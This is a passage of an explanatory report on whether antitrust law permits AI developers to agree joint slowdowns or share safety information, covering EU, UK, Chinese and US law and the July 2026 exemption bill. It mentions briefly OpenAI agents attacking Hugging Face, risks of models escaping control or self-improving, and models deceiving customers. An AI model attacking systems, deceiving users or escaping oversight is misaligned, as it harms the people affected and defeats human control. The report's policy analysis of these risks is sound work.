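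Later events supported the ACM on this last point. Its 2020 follow-up study found that supermarkets had introduced their own welfare standards, which went further than the rejected agreement.

The method counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that customers care about it, so the chickens' suffering had no value of its own in the calculation. If an authority assessed a pacing agreement this way, it could ask subscribers how much they would pay to lower the risk to everyone else. But surveys on chicken are easier to trust, because people buy chicken every week and have no experience of an AI catastrophe.

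Shoppers can also get better chicken by choosing a different pack, whereas a subscriber who switches to a careful AI developer is still exposed to the risks that careless developers create. An authority would therefore need to ask what subscribers would pay for all developers to slow down, rather than for a safer product of their own. This difference also makes the success of the supermarkets' separate schemes weaker evidence that AI developers could solve the problem separately.

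### Green agreements as a model for safety

In 2023, the European Commission added a chapter on sustainability agreements to its horizontal guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors. The chapter includes a safe harbour for common standards that meet six conditions. The table shows how those conditions apply to a shared safety test whose results developers publish, and to a six-month pause agreed by the four leading developers.

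| Condition | Shared safety test | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Any interested competitor can help develop the standard through an open process | Can meet it | Can meet it |
| Companies that don't want to take part need not comply | Can meet it | Can meet it, but outsiders may overtake |
| Members may adopt stricter standards | Can meet it | Can meet it |
| Members share no more sensitive information than necessary | Can meet it | Difficult if they check each other's training plans |
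| Everyone has fair access to the result | Can meet it | Can meet it |
| No significant rise in price or fall in quality, or a combined market share of at most 20% | Likely to meet it | Likely to fail |

The chapter also makes it easier to show that consumers share in the benefit, because it counts "collective benefits", which people receive whether or not they buy the product. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. But the customers' share of the collective benefit must outweigh what the agreement costs them, so the delay that costs customers $1 billion would still fail.

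Britain has gone further for climate change. In its guidance on green agreements, also published in 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counts the benefits of a climate agreement to all UK consumers, not just those who buy the affected products, because climate change threatens everyone. An AI catastrophe arguably would too. Under a similar rule for AI, the same delay would pass, with a net gain of $4 billion if everyone affected lives in the UK.

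The CMA also invites companies to discuss green agreements with it in advance. If it raises no concerns and the companies have told it everything relevant, it will not fine them later. A similar policy for safety agreements could give the same protection to AI developers, who would otherwise risk a fine if their lawyers' predictions were wrong.

Neither the EU nor the British guidance was written for AI safety. The EU defines sustainability broadly enough to include resilient infrastructure and animal welfare, so developers could try to fit AI safety into it. The British guidance covers only environmental aims, and its lenient rule applies only to climate change. Neither document binds the courts, so customers could still sue.

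Constantin describes the sustainability safe harbour as the only one the Commission has written for standards between competitors, but the same guidelines have a separate chapter on standards in general. Under that chapter, a standard normally won't restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms. AI developers can already use that route for a common safety test, but they have no similar route for a limit on the pace of development.

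### What European and British officials have said

The Commission has given mixed signals since September 2026. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said on 16 September that she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Earlier, when reporters asked about Amodei's proposal, a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said he knew of no contact from Anthropic and that the Commission would not hold such bilateral discussions anyway, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. He referred to the AI Act rather than competition law.

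Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, supported regulating AI but wanted it to develop in competitive markets that avoid concentrated power (laSexta, *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*). On 17 September, she also argued that competition in AI reduces risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

Von der Leyen's support would not make a pacing agreement lawful. The Commission's guidelines allow a lower fine when public authorities encouraged the conduct, but national authorities and private claimants could still bring their own cases.

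The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does not seem to have taken a public position on pacing. Its statement of 24 November about Meta's new AI agent covers the duty to treat consumers fairly but does not discuss agreements between developers (CMA, 2026).

### China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology or products. Article 20 exempts agreements for purposes including research, common standards and public interests such as saving energy, protecting the environment and relieving disasters. AI safety is not listed, but the public interests named are only examples, so it could qualify as another. Companies seeking an exemption must also prove that their agreement won't severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefit.

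Those two requirements do not apply to an agreement that protects China's legitimate interests in foreign trade, or to other cases specified by law or by the State Council, China's cabinet. The government could therefore exempt a pacing agreement between Chinese developers without amending the law.

The law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China, and fines range from 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so it would be hard to show that a pause between them harmed competition there. But the regulator can put pressure on American technology companies in other ways. In September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, it announced a preliminary finding that the chipmaker Nvidia had broken the law.

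China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of global AI governance, according to Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI. The accusation is political, but it also matches a common concern in competition law that established companies will use a joint standard to hold back a challenger. Amodei's plan leaves China until last, which makes the accusation easier to defend.

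## How could a government remove the legal obstacle?

An American official can't make a pacing agreement lawful just by approving of it. The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), a criminal prosecution over petrol prices. In 1935 and 1936, large oil companies in the Midwest agreed to buy surplus petrol from small refiners to stop it dragging prices down. Federal officials had earlier encouraged the industry to stabilise prices under a New Deal statute, which the Supreme Court struck down in May 1935. The companies argued that officials had known about the buying and approved of it. The Court upheld the convictions, reasoning that even if government employees had "winked at" the scheme, Congress had laid down a specific way to obtain immunity and the companies hadn't used it.

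### What a "waiver" could mean

Amodei asked for a waiver, but no federal agency has a general power to waive antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind subscribers or state attorneys general, so the developer in the earlier example would still face $360 million in trebled damages. The agencies can also explain how they read an existing exemption, as the FTC did for workers' organisations in January 2025, but Mondaq points out that an interpretation cannot create a new one. For full protection, the developers need Congress to pass a law or an official to use a power that Congress has already granted.

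Anthropic had earlier asked regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination current law permits, in a 2024 submission to a federal agency that Felstead quotes.

An official promise gives more protection in a criminal case. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a company accused of dumping waste in a river could defend itself by showing that the government's reading of the law had misled it. An executive who joined a project that the Justice Department had approved could try the same defence if prosecutors changed their minds, but it wouldn't help against a customer who sued for damages.

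### The White House accord

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does not change antitrust law. It is the same kind of official encouragement that failed to protect the oil companies. Its promises about auditors and internal controls carry little antitrust risk anyway.

The accord may still help the companies in court. If they meet to write those standards, they have an innocent explanation for meeting, so a judge should be slower to infer a conspiracy. The administration would also find it awkward to sue over meetings it had invited. But if the companies compared training schedules at the same meetings, the accord would not protect them from lawsuits by subscribers or states. The companies also cannot use the accord to explain the talks that the subscribers complain about, because the subscribers sued eleven days before the companies signed it.

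### Guidance and review letters

The easiest step for the agencies is to issue a policy statement. On 17 September 2026 Stanley Woodward, the head of the Antitrust Division, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover threats from AI, according to the Argentine outlet Perfil. He had offered to meet with developers, but none had yet asked to. When developers later approached regulators, they wanted a broad exemption rather than guidance, Law360 reported on 7 October.

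The FTC would probably have to agree to any joint statement. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, dismissed the exemption as "moat-digging", according to Mondaq, but he doesn't necessarily oppose guidance. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Ferguson voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old collaboration guidelines. Felstead wants the agencies to bring them back with explicit safe harbours for AI safety research. The agencies do not seem to have done so by the end of November.

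One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance. That flexibility is useful while the technology is changing quickly, but it makes guidance a weak basis for a project lasting several years. For example, companies that had relied on the 2000 guidelines lost them through a single vote.

A business review letter covers one project. The developers describe their plan to the Justice Department in writing and supply the documents it asks for. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it might, or decline to take a position. It normally publishes the request and its answer. It also reserves the right to sue later, although according to its rules it has never brought a criminal case against a company that disclosed everything.

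The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so it would not help with the talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun by September. It can also be slow. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in the national security law journal Just Security, says that a review often takes months, which is too long when engineers need to warn each other about a danger. The agencies can choose to work faster, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic when they promised answers on health projects within seven days.

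A letter from the department could settle doubts about whether a shared testing programme is lawful. Developers that proposed the six-month pause would probably get an unfavourable answer, because their contract would look much like an agreement to limit output.

### Smaller damages in return for notice

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits damages for joint research that companies report to the government, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow such agreements when they demonstrably reduce a risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and Congress could limit it to specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

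To qualify under this amendment, the six-month pause would need a better trigger than a calendar date. If it did qualify, the court would have to use the rule of reason, and subscribers who won could recover only their actual losses. But the developers could still lose because of the engineers' case, unless Congress also said that a lower risk of catastrophe counts as a benefit.

A Just Security article argues that notification is generally unsuitable for AI safety because the work moves too fast for formal contracts. This is a good objection when researchers at two companies want to discuss a flaw they found that morning, but it is weaker for a pause, which would need a written agreement anyway.

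### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law that dates from the Korean War, lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors. It offers much stronger protection, in return for close supervision:

1. The President, or a senior official to whom the President has delegated the power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.
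2. A delegated official consults the Attorney General and the FTC's chair, and needs the Attorney General's approval before meeting the companies.
3. The government announces the meetings in advance, runs them and keeps a full transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and approves it.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that having no agreement would not achieve it either.

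Companies that prove they followed the approved agreement then have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including private suits and claims under similar state laws. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

The Act's main powers were due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed them, but section 708 is exempt and has no end date. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to sponsor an agreement that let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The agreement took effect in August, nearly five months after President Trump delegated the power. In 2025 the Energy Department began using section 708 for companies in the nuclear fuel supply chain.

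Those agreements were meant to increase supply, whereas a pacing agreement would reduce it. The section's title refers to preparedness and expanding production. Still, the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an official could argue that developers need to coordinate to keep AI agents out of power grids and hospitals. A joint testing programme would be easier to justify than a halt in training, for which the Attorney General would have to explain why joint testing wasn't enough.

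Section 708 is probably the strongest tool the federal government could use without a new law. Using it is politically difficult because the President or a delegated official has to want the agreement. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### The exemption before Congress

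On 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914, with seven more sponsors from both parties. It applies to six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
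- AI substantially helps someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that could lead to any of these dangers.
- Weak security exposes an AI system to these dangers or gives one of the four countries access to it.

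The bill would let companies share information and help each other deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, as long as they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. Felstead's March article had proposed an exemption for sharing safety information. The bill goes considerably further by also covering joint delays.

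The four developers in the earlier hypothetical could use this exemption for their six-month pause. Their notice would name loss of control and self-improving AI as the risks. The bill sets no waiting period and does not require the department's approval, so they could stop training the day after they send the notice. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so subscribers might not find out why new models were delayed.

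If subscribers did sue, the developers would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Under the bill, other purposes could play only an insubstantial part, so an email in which an executive welcomed six months to catch up with the leader could defeat the defence. But the developers would not have to prove that the pause made anyone safer, or that a milder restriction would have failed.

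Under the bill, the Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a pause, even if the developers acted in good faith. The Attorney General would have to show that the pause was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall, for example because it might let a careless developer abroad take the lead.

The bill's clause keeping price fixing, market division and boycotts illegal applies only to sharing information and assistance. A summary by the office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) lists all three as illegal without this qualification. The qualification makes little difference for price fixing, because an agreement on subscription prices isn't a limit on AI development or use, but it could matter for boycotts. If developers jointly refused to give a new model to certain customers, they could call this a limit on release, and a court would have to decide whether the exemption covered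 it.

The exemption would apply to both state and federal antitrust law, as long as the state law doesn't conflict with the federal one. It could hardly protect the companies from the subscribers' claims about September 2026, because the companies would have needed to send the notice before any slowdown began.

### Could companies rely on a conditional exemption?

An exemption with conditions can lead to lawsuits over whether the conditions were met. After the government sued MIT and the Ivy League over financial aid, Congress let universities agree on how to assess need if they admitted all students without considering their ability to pay. In 2022 former students sued a group of leading universities, claiming that some of them had favoured wealthy applicants and so had never qualified for the exemption. By early 2024 ten universities had settled for a total of $284 million without admitting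 wrongdoing.

AI developers could face the same problem with the words "exclusive purpose". The exemption would be an affirmative defence, which a company raises after someone has sued it. A judge might not be able to rule on a company's purpose until the company had handed over its internal documents. The developers would be much more likely to win than under current law, but they would still have to pay their lawyers and might prefer to settle.

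In Just Security, members of the Law Reform Institute argue that the conditions are worth accepting because guidance is not enough given the risk of private lawsuits and state claims. They advised the bill's sponsors, so their article is advocacy for the bill, not an independent assessment. It describes useful agreements that companies might currently avoid. For example, a recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review new models before release. If several companies wanted to allow 90 days, each might hold back for fear of losing customers during the extra 60, and an agreement that they would all wait 90 days would solve that problem.

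The article also contains some of the better evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect companies that copy their models. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He was describing a specific discussion that didn't happen, but he speaks for companies that would benefit from the exemption. Google supports the bill, according to Schiff's office.

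The bill does not seem to have reached a vote by the end of November. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Congress was still working on the final defence bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. If the exemption doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

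### A limit set by law

Congress could also impose the limit itself, so that the developers wouldn't need an agreement. It already has several AI safety bills to choose from, including Anthropic's draft, but most of what is known about that draft concerns dangerous models rather than the pace of development.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft bill, which Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress. Large developers would have to test their models and let registered outside evaluators review them. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and threatened either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.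 The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

A developer that obeyed such an order would not risk liability under section 1 of the Sherman Act. But its rivals could keep training, so the law would not replace a pacing agreement unless it applied the same limit to every frontier developer, as the speed limits in Amodei's November essay would. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Congress had passed neither by the end of November.

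Regulation can sometimes displace antitrust law even when a statute doesn't mention it. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused leading investment banks of conspiring to make buyers of newly issued shares pay extra, for instance by requiring them to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust claims because they were clearly incompatible with securities law. It relied on four points:

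- The securities regulator had the power to supervise this conduct.
- It was using that power.
- Antitrust courts might forbid what the regulator allowed.
- The conduct was central to the market that the regulator supervised.

AI developers can't make this argument today, because no federal regulator supervises how fast they train models. If Congress created a regulator that regularly approved joint limits, developers would have a much better case. However, courts are reluctant to infer an exemption, and Congress can rule one out, as it did in the telecommunications law at issue in *Trinko*. That law expressly preserved antitrust law, so Verizon could not claim that the regulation made it immune. A company that wants to rely on a future AI law should ask Congress to state the exemption explicitly.

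### Could California authorise a slowdown?

A state can sometimes protect companies from federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California programme that restricted sales of raisins to keep prices up. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not prevent a state from regulating its own economy, even in ways that limit competition.

The state has to do more than give companies permission. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court required the state to have a clear policy of replacing competition and to actively supervise the arrangement. California's arrangement failed because the state enforced wine prices set by private companies without reviewing whether they were reasonable. North Carolina's dental board lost its case for a similar reason in 2015. Practising dentists controlled the board and had used it to drive cheaper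 teeth-whitening businesses out of the market without adequate supervision by state officials.

California could therefore pass a law that lets developers propose joint training limits, but state officials would have to examine each limit and be able to reject or change it. Giving an industry standards body official status would not be enough. With state supervision in place, federal enforcers and private plaintiffs could not use federal antitrust law against the approved limits. Other states might still object under their own laws, since a delay in California would affect customers everywhere, and Congress could override the programme.

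### Comparing the options

The table lists the options roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Option | Whom it binds | What it covers | Time needed | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | No one, though the agencies usually follow it | Mainly research and technical warnings | Months | Ordinary enforcement |
| Business review letter | No one, though the Justice Department rarely reverses itself | One proposed project | Days to months | The department examines the plan first |
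| Notification under the research Act | All plaintiffs, but it only limits damages and ensures the rule of reason | Joint research, but not limits on output | Little, once the companies file | Public notice |
| Supervised state programme | Anyone suing under federal antitrust law | Limits that the state approves | A new state law, then a review of each limit | State officials can change or reject limits |
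| Section 708 agreement | Federal enforcers, states and private plaintiffs | Whatever the approved agreement specifies | Nearly five months in 2020 | Official meetings, transcripts and approval by the Attorney General |
| Exemption bill of July 2026 | Federal enforcers, states and private plaintiffs | Cooperation and joint delays aimed at six risks | An act of Congress, then a notice for each delay | The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a harmful delay |
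| Limit set by law | Every developer and every plaintiff | Only what the law requires | An act of Congress | A regulator or court |

Congress took 20 months to turn the agencies' 2014 cybersecurity statement into a statute. If the agencies published AI guidance in January 2027 and Congress worked at the same speed, the exemption would become law in September 2028.

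## Would relaxing antitrust law make AI safer or only protect the leading companies?

It could do both. An exemption for a joint slowdown might give developers time for safety work and also spare them the cost of racing each other. An exemption for sharing warnings about dangerous models would benefit the companies much less commercially, and fewer critics object to it. The two sides are often discussing different proposals, with critics attacking a slowdown and supporters defending warnings and tests.

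### The companies want protection from rivals

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026 that his alarm bells go off when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, a combination he has called moat-digging. The exemption would let the leading developers compete less hard with each other, and the regulations would stop anyone else from taking advantage of that. The Indian Express reports that Ferguson was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic.

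Without the regulations, a slowdown would be a poor way to protect the leaders. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders paused for six months and the makers of open models kept up their pace, the open models would overtake the leaders' about two months before the pause ended. The makers of open models might also slow down, though, if they learn a lot from the leaders' models. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Ferguson himself had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling.

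If a licensing rule also held back the outsiders, the leaders could spend less on training without fear of being overtaken. According to The American Conservative, this is the real attraction, since the leading developers lose money partly because they have to keep up with each other. Regulation also costs small companies more relative to their revenue. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million.

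Some competitors agree with Ferguson. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but says they shouldn't be written by a few Silicon Valley companies, which he calls a cartel. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that the French developer Mistral and others accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral would not slow down, according to *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026).

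Cohere and Mistral have commercial interests too, but a company outside a cartel usually gains when the members hold back, because it can win their customers. If Gomez and Mensch expected only the American leaders to slow down, they would have little commercial reason to object. Their complaints make more sense if they expect the leaders' standards to bind their own companies as well, or if they hope to attract customers who distrust Silicon Valley.

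Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to Townhall. Gomez compares the evaluators to credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US securities regulator gave official status to three agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they graded. It later recognised several others, but mergers had brought the number back to three 25 years later, and those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. This is a good argument against letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators, but a weaker one against an antitrust exemption, because the agencies' status did not give them permission to make agreements with each other.

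The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that a rule can be good even if some of its supporters profit from it. The American Conservative itself mentions "bootleggers and Baptists", an economist's phrase for the two groups that benefit from a ban on selling alcohol. We can't judge the ban by the bootleggers' profits. A more useful test is what the companies would have to give up. Townhall noted that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. By November, however, he was saying that a developer should remain liable for carelessness even if it complied with a safety law.

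Anthropic's draft bill also applies only to large developers, so a start-up would be exempt until it grew large. But The American Conservative points out that a size threshold doesn't rule out a cartel. During the Depression, the president of General Electric proposed government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan covered only companies with at least 50 employees.

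The objection that relaxing antitrust law would only protect the leading companies applies strongly to a joint slowdown and to any standard that outsiders must meet. It hardly applies to sharing a warning about a jailbreak, as long as developers outside the group can get the warning too.

### The law already allows real safety work

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argues that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective AI products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division in the same period, considers genuine safety collaboration lawful but says AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make their products safe. Both remarks appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Kanter took a similar position while in office. Brookings reports that when a journalist asked him in 2024 whether media companies could cooperate against misinformation,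 he replied that the law allows efforts to improve safety in the right circumstances, but that such efforts need not reduce competition.

Supporters of an exemption reply that companies avoid lawful work when they can't be sure it is lawful. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the case about makers of gypsum board who phoned each other to check prices, the Supreme Court was concerned that executives might avoid useful conduct near the legal line if an honest mistake could lead to criminal punishment. It therefore required proof of intent in criminal cases, but it did not relax the rules for civil suits, which are the larger threat to AI developers.

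Kanter and Khan also can't speak for private plaintiffs. Mondaq warns that some may sue companies over legitimate safety measures. The subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay. Their suit was over an alleged slowdown, so it is weaker evidence that sharing test results is risky. The Frontier Model Forum's testimony that its members avoided discussing model copying is more relevant, although it comes from an interested party.

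Kanter's argument is strongest against an exemption for sharing information, because much of that sharing is already lawful and official guidance could settle many of the remaining doubts. It is weaker against an exemption for a pacing agreement. Even if he is right about legitimate collaboration, developers that want a pacing agreement would still need an exemption, because the agreement is probably illegal.

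### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 survey on agreements to slow AI down for safety offered contributors two answers. One was that no exemption is needed, because existing law is enough to separate genuine safety cooperation from a naked restraint of trade. The other was that companies need an exemption or guidance, because such agreements are risky whatever the motive.

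Most contributors opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance. One feared Congress would write an incoherent law and preferred business review letters, but also had doubts about today's agencies. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent the risks themselves. At least one was open to an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

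The survey is useful for its arguments but is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think. The Chamber lobbies for businesses, many of which would welcome clearer permission to work with competitors. It chose the contributors and published their answers without naming them or saying how many there were. The survey's second option also combined guidance with an exemption, so a contributor who wanted guidance but no exemption had no suitable option.

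Contributors may have had different conduct in mind. The question was about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, but one contributor wrote that existing law could handle "legitimate cooperation", which might mean no more than shared tests. A majority against an exemption therefore doesn't show that most contributors consider a joint slowdown lawful. Some may oppose an exemption because they want a slowdown to remain illegal.

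### Public rules should do the job instead

Some critics accept that AI may need limits but don't want the companies to set them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Gomez, Cohere's CEO, told an investment summit in Toronto that the solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

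A private agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and Mistral has already said it won't slow down. The signatories would also choose the limit themselves, and the customers and competitors it affects would have no right to be heard.

The American electricity industry shows what can go wrong with voluntary rules. Power companies had their own standards for preventing blackouts, but nobody could enforce them. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in a blackout. Two years later, Congress passed a law making such standards mandatory. An industry-led body still develops them under a federal regulator's supervision, and Brookings recommends this arrangement as a model for AI.

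Supporters of an exemption reply that Congress might limit training too late. Amodei worries about what AI agents could do within 6 to 12 months, and in the electricity case Congress acted only after the disaster. But Congress would also have to pass the exemption, so urgency favors an exemption only if it is easier to pass than a limit. It may be, because a law that limits training has to define exactly what it limits, whereas the July 2026 bill leaves that to the companies. Urgency is a better argument for using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which requires no new law.

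Public regulators can protect established companies too. Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry and approved no new major carriers in 40 years. Ferguson and Gomez agree about the exemption but may disagree about the alternative, since Ferguson is wary of the regulations that the companies want, while Gomez wants the government to lead.

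This objection, too, applies to a joint slowdown, but few people would want one developer to wait for a new law before warning another about a flaw.

### Competition itself makes AI safer

If customers leave a developer whose models leak data or deceive them, its rivals have good reason to be more careful. Rivals also gain by finding and publicising each other's faults, so no regulator has to pay them to do it.

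Customers can also turn to another supplier when one lets them down. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to work out what had happened. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic's models were no help because their safeguards limit questions about cybersecurity, so Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model with fewer restrictions. If every developer had agreed to the same safeguards, the victim of the attack might have had nothing to use. (Other attackers might also have found their work harder.)

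But customers bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so even well-informed ones won't pay enough to prevent it. They also can't learn much from a company's record about its risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless developer still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the careful one, so customers would have trouble telling them apart before a disaster. Competition can therefore do a lot to reduce faults that customers meet every week, but much less to reduce the dangers that Amodei gives as his reason to slow down.

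Developers that slow down together can still compete on safety, provided that each can exceed any common standard. But if developers promise to report faults only to each other, the public loses the criticism that rivals would otherwise have published. An information-sharing agreement should therefore leave every member free to publish what it finds once the others have had time to fix the problem.

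### Fewer, closer developers share the same blind spots

Cooperation can also make developers more alike. Suppose four developers' models all have the same dangerous flaw, and each developer runs its own test, which has a 10% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four miss the flaw is only 1 in 10,000. If the developers switch to a better, shared test that has a 2% chance of missing it, the chance that they all miss it rises to 1 in 50. Real tests are not fully independent, because developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, but running four separate tests can still be safer than sharing a better one.

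All four developers benefit from the low figure only if one that finds the flaw tells the others. If they keep their results secret, each still has a 10% chance of overlooking it. The safest arrangement in this example is to test separately and share the findings. The objection is therefore a good reason not to merge all testing into one programme, but it supports the kind of information sharing that the 2014 cybersecurity statement encouraged.

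The leading companies are already closely connected. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its technology until 2032, according to AI Central, while Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. The American Conservative warns that the government may come to depend on a few AI suppliers and be unwilling to let them fail. Regular meetings about training plans would bring these companies closer and give them more collective influence over officials.

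How a slowdown affects this concentration depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, their challengers can catch up and power becomes less concentrated, although the safety benefit also shrinks. If everyone has to move at the same pace, the leaders stay ahead.

### Have earlier exemptions stayed narrow?

Supporters of an exemption can answer many of these objections by promising to keep it narrow, supervised and temporary. Past exemptions offer some evidence on whether such promises last. One example in the table is airline alliances, which Kallay (2025) discussed as a senior Justice Department official in her speech *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry*. Two of the other examples come from Gomez and The American Conservative.

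| Exemption | What it allowed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| National Industrial Recovery Act (1933) | Industries wrote codes of fair competition for government approval | Officials approved more than 500 codes before the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935 |
| US insurance (1945) | Insurers could cooperate where states regulated them | Courts read it narrowly, and Congress ended most of it for health insurers in 2021 |
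| Joint research (1984) | Companies that notified the government faced smaller damages | Congress added joint production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004 |
| European car sales (1985) | Carmakers could control who sold and serviced their cars | The Commission renewed it, tightened it in 2002 and still keeps special rules for repairs and parts |
| University financial aid (1992) | Universities could agree on principles for assessing need | Congress kept renewing a temporary law until it lapsed in 2022 |
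| International airline alliances | Airlines could coordinate fares and schedules with official approval | Officials can withdraw approval, as they moved to do for Delta and Aeromexico in 2025 |

The 1933 law is the most worrying precedent. It came to cover most of American industry within two years, and some companies kept coordinating after it ended. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, for example, were still buying up surplus petrol in 1936. But any industry could apply under that law, whereas the AI bill of July 2026 covers one technology and six kinds of risk.

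The other exemptions mostly stayed within their intended scope but lasted a long time. Health insurers kept theirs for more than 75 years, and the universities' temporary law lasted three decades. That law also seems to have done little, since Congress's auditors found in 2006 that it had not significantly affected what students paid. A narrow exemption may achieve little even if it causes little harm.

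These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they don't show how often exemptions grow, but they do suggest that supervision matters. Kallay said some airline alliances resemble mergers, but American officials approve each one separately and can reverse their decisions. The Transportation Department exempted a partnership between Delta and Aeromexico in 2016, then ordered the airlines to end it after deciding that restrictions at Mexico City's airport were harming competition. The airlines challenged the order in court. The AI bill provides less supervision, because a joint pause would not need official approval.

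An end date would force Congress to review the exemption, but it could also interrupt useful work for unrelated reasons, as the stalemate over renewing the 2015 cybersecurity act shows.

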